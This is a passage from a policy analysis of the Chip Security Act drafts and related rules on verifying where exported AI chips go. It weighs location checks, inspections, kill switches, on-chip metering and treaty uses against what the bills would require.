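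But under the 2026 versions of the bill, Commerce could identify improvements and leave them voluntary, whereas the May 2025 version would have obliged it to require them.

### How companies could comply without a chip feature

Huizenga's June text lists three acceptable mechanisms and lets Commerce approve others.

- Inspectors make periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be.
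- A company confirms periodically that all its chips are accounted for.
- A trusted landmark server times a chip's replies, using secure software or firmware.

The bill uses "attestation" to mean a confirmation by people at the company, not a message that a chip signs. Only the landmark check needs a governance feature.

The company option requires a US company or its subsidiary to keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Microsoft could probably do this at a data center it runs in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company renting out its own GPUs could not, so it would need inspections, landmark checks or something else that Commerce approved. Since Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies, it could reserve the landmark checks for buyers it considers risky.

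Inspections are a weak substitute if owners can predict them. Rehman points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, not random ones, so an owner could prepare for each visit. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly used dummy servers to do this. Commerce could fix this by making surprise visits, or by adopting Avellar and Grunewald's idea of calling in randomly chosen chips, which would fit under the "other mechanisms" option.

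The chip feature may have an advantage on cost. Commerce must recommend mechanisms that are effective and cost-effective, and in CSET's simulations, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. But Commerce would also hear from chipmakers who prefer paperwork.

The break-even formula from the previous section shows the effect. Suppose a firmware location check costs $1 million, saves six months and has a 40 percent chance of being used, since the bill may fail or Commerce may choose inspections instead. Each month saved would have to be worth about $420,000 for the sponsor to break even. A $10 million companion chip for location checks might save 12 months but have only a 2 percent chance of being used, since the bill does not direct Commerce to require new hardware for that purpose. Each month saved would have to be worth about $42 million, or 100 times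 as much.

The June text would also let Commerce waive the whole requirement if the mechanisms would unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if other export powers had failed to deal with foreign chips that escape the rule. Commerce would have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days in advance. It might cite evidence such as Chinese chipmakers' sales of "tracking-free" products.

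### Kill switches, geofencing and new hardware

All of Huizenga's drafts list things that the bill does not direct Commerce to do. Commerce does not have to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's capability, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. It also does not have to require a location check that involves physical changes to hardware.

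The June text leaves Commerce's other export control powers as they are, so in principle officials could still demand an off-switch as a condition of a license. But the act would not instruct them to, and a company fighting the demand could point out that Congress had left the off-switch out.

The act's exclusions cover off-switches, licensing and bandwidth limits, which all hinder a chip's capability, so the law most likely to require these mechanisms would not. FlexHEG's guarantee processor could still sign reports under the act's terms, but its ability to block workloads would serve no purpose there, and neither would the fuses that destroy a chip after tampering.

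The bar on physical changes applies to location checks, and the later reviews must cover ways to prevent tampering. Commerce could therefore consider a tamper-evident enclosure as an improvement, provided that it did not slow the chip down.

Metering and workload verification fall outside the act for a different reason. The first rule concerns where chips have gone, which a count of training operations does not show. The act also does not apply to chips in the United States, where American developers do much of their training, so it would not help a regulator check compliance with a domestic limit on training runs.

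The requirement covers old chips only partly, because it applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. An H100 that stays with its owner in Singapore would not be covered, but selling it to another company there could bring it under the rule. Nvidia's signed firmware check does not yet work on Hopper chips such as the H100 outside Confidential Computing mode, so a firmware retrofit would help sellers of used Hopper chips meet the requirement.

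### The AI Action Plan and the remote-access rule

The executive branch has asked for less than Congress. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Commerce Department, the White House science office and the National Security Council work with industry to explore "new and existing" location verification features to ensure that advanced chips were not in countries of concern. The plan set no deadline and placed no duty on chipmakers. Its mention of existing features was still useful to engineers, because it suggested that officials might accept software on current chips.

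Commerce has since made a binding rule about a different problem, which is that Chinese companies can use American chips without importing them by renting time on machines in other countries. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

No chip feature that engineers have prepared would do much to enforce this rule, because neither location checks nor power readings identify a cloud company's customers. On-chip metering could help show whether the computing power was "significant", but an honest operator's billing records already give that figure. The regulator lacks the customer's true identity, which a shell company may hide. Identity checks and audits of cloud companies are the natural tools for finding it.

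The opening assessment in Huizenga's June text would cover ways to verify whether someone had illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the requirement that follows covers only diversion. Commerce might recommend research into features that record who uses a chip, but the text would not instruct it to require them.

### Other governments and treaties

Laws elsewhere rely on what companies report. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Ansari found that the law provides no independent technical way to check how many operations a developer used. A trustworthy meter in the chips would let regulators do so, but the law does not require one, and developers can estimate the figure themselves.

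In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to add the three chip bills to the defense bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The June text covers exports to any foreign country, so it could apply to the H200s that Washington still lets into China case by case, unless Commerce used its power to vary the rule by region. If the text became law, the Chinese regulator would have a documented American requirement to object to, which it lacked in the H20 dispute.

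FlexHEG, proof of training and on-chip metering would suit a treaty between rival governments, but no such treaty exists yet. In July 2026, industry leaders asked Washington for help with tools to pace AI development, but they wanted support for research, not a rule requiring the tools.

A modest provision of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip. Rehman wants Congress to make the record compulsory, partly because inspectors might one day need it to verify a treaty. It would show inspectors which buildings to visit, but not what the chips were computing.

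### Whether readiness brings mandates

The table sets the features against the laws and bills that might use them.

| Feature | How far preparation has gone | Legal customer |
|---|---|---|
| Location check in software or firmware | In use on customers' chips, though not yet against determined cheats | The Chip Security Act, as one of several options |
| Standard for landmark servers | Not written | Commerce would need one for its rule, if it chose landmark checks |
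| Tamper-evident enclosure | Prototypes | Possibly the act's later reviews |
| Metering and workload verification | Research and early prototypes | None, although the EU's AI Act depends on the numbers |
| Licensing, off-switches and bandwidth limits | Mostly research | None, and the act leaves out anything that hinders a chip |
| Complete flexHEG | Separate parts only | None without a treaty |

Location checks are the only feature with both working products and a likely mandate, and the products and the push for a mandate seem to have helped each other. Chips already contained signing hardware when lawmakers wrote the bill, and Nvidia made its monitoring service compulsory for some foreign customers as the bill approached a vote.

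Yet the bill became less strict as the technology improved. Between May 2025 and June 2026, the deadline doubled, it became easier to substitute inspections for location checks, and improvements went from compulsory to optional. Rehman assumes that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association explains the longer deadline. That is plausible, and it suggests that having a working feature lets lawmakers require it but doesn't make them want to.

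The Chip Security Act also does not require an open root of trust, although one, OpenTitan, is already in laptops. Lawmakers excluded kill switches by name when nobody had publicly built one of the proposed designs into an AI chip, so they were objecting to what kill switches do, not to how ready the designs were.

Foster's planned 2027 bill on license checks could change that. If it carried the same "feasible and appropriate" clause, Commerce could impose the requirement only if license checks were already practical on the day the bill became law. Anyone who builds a working prototype before then would help decide what the government could require, whether or not they support the bill.
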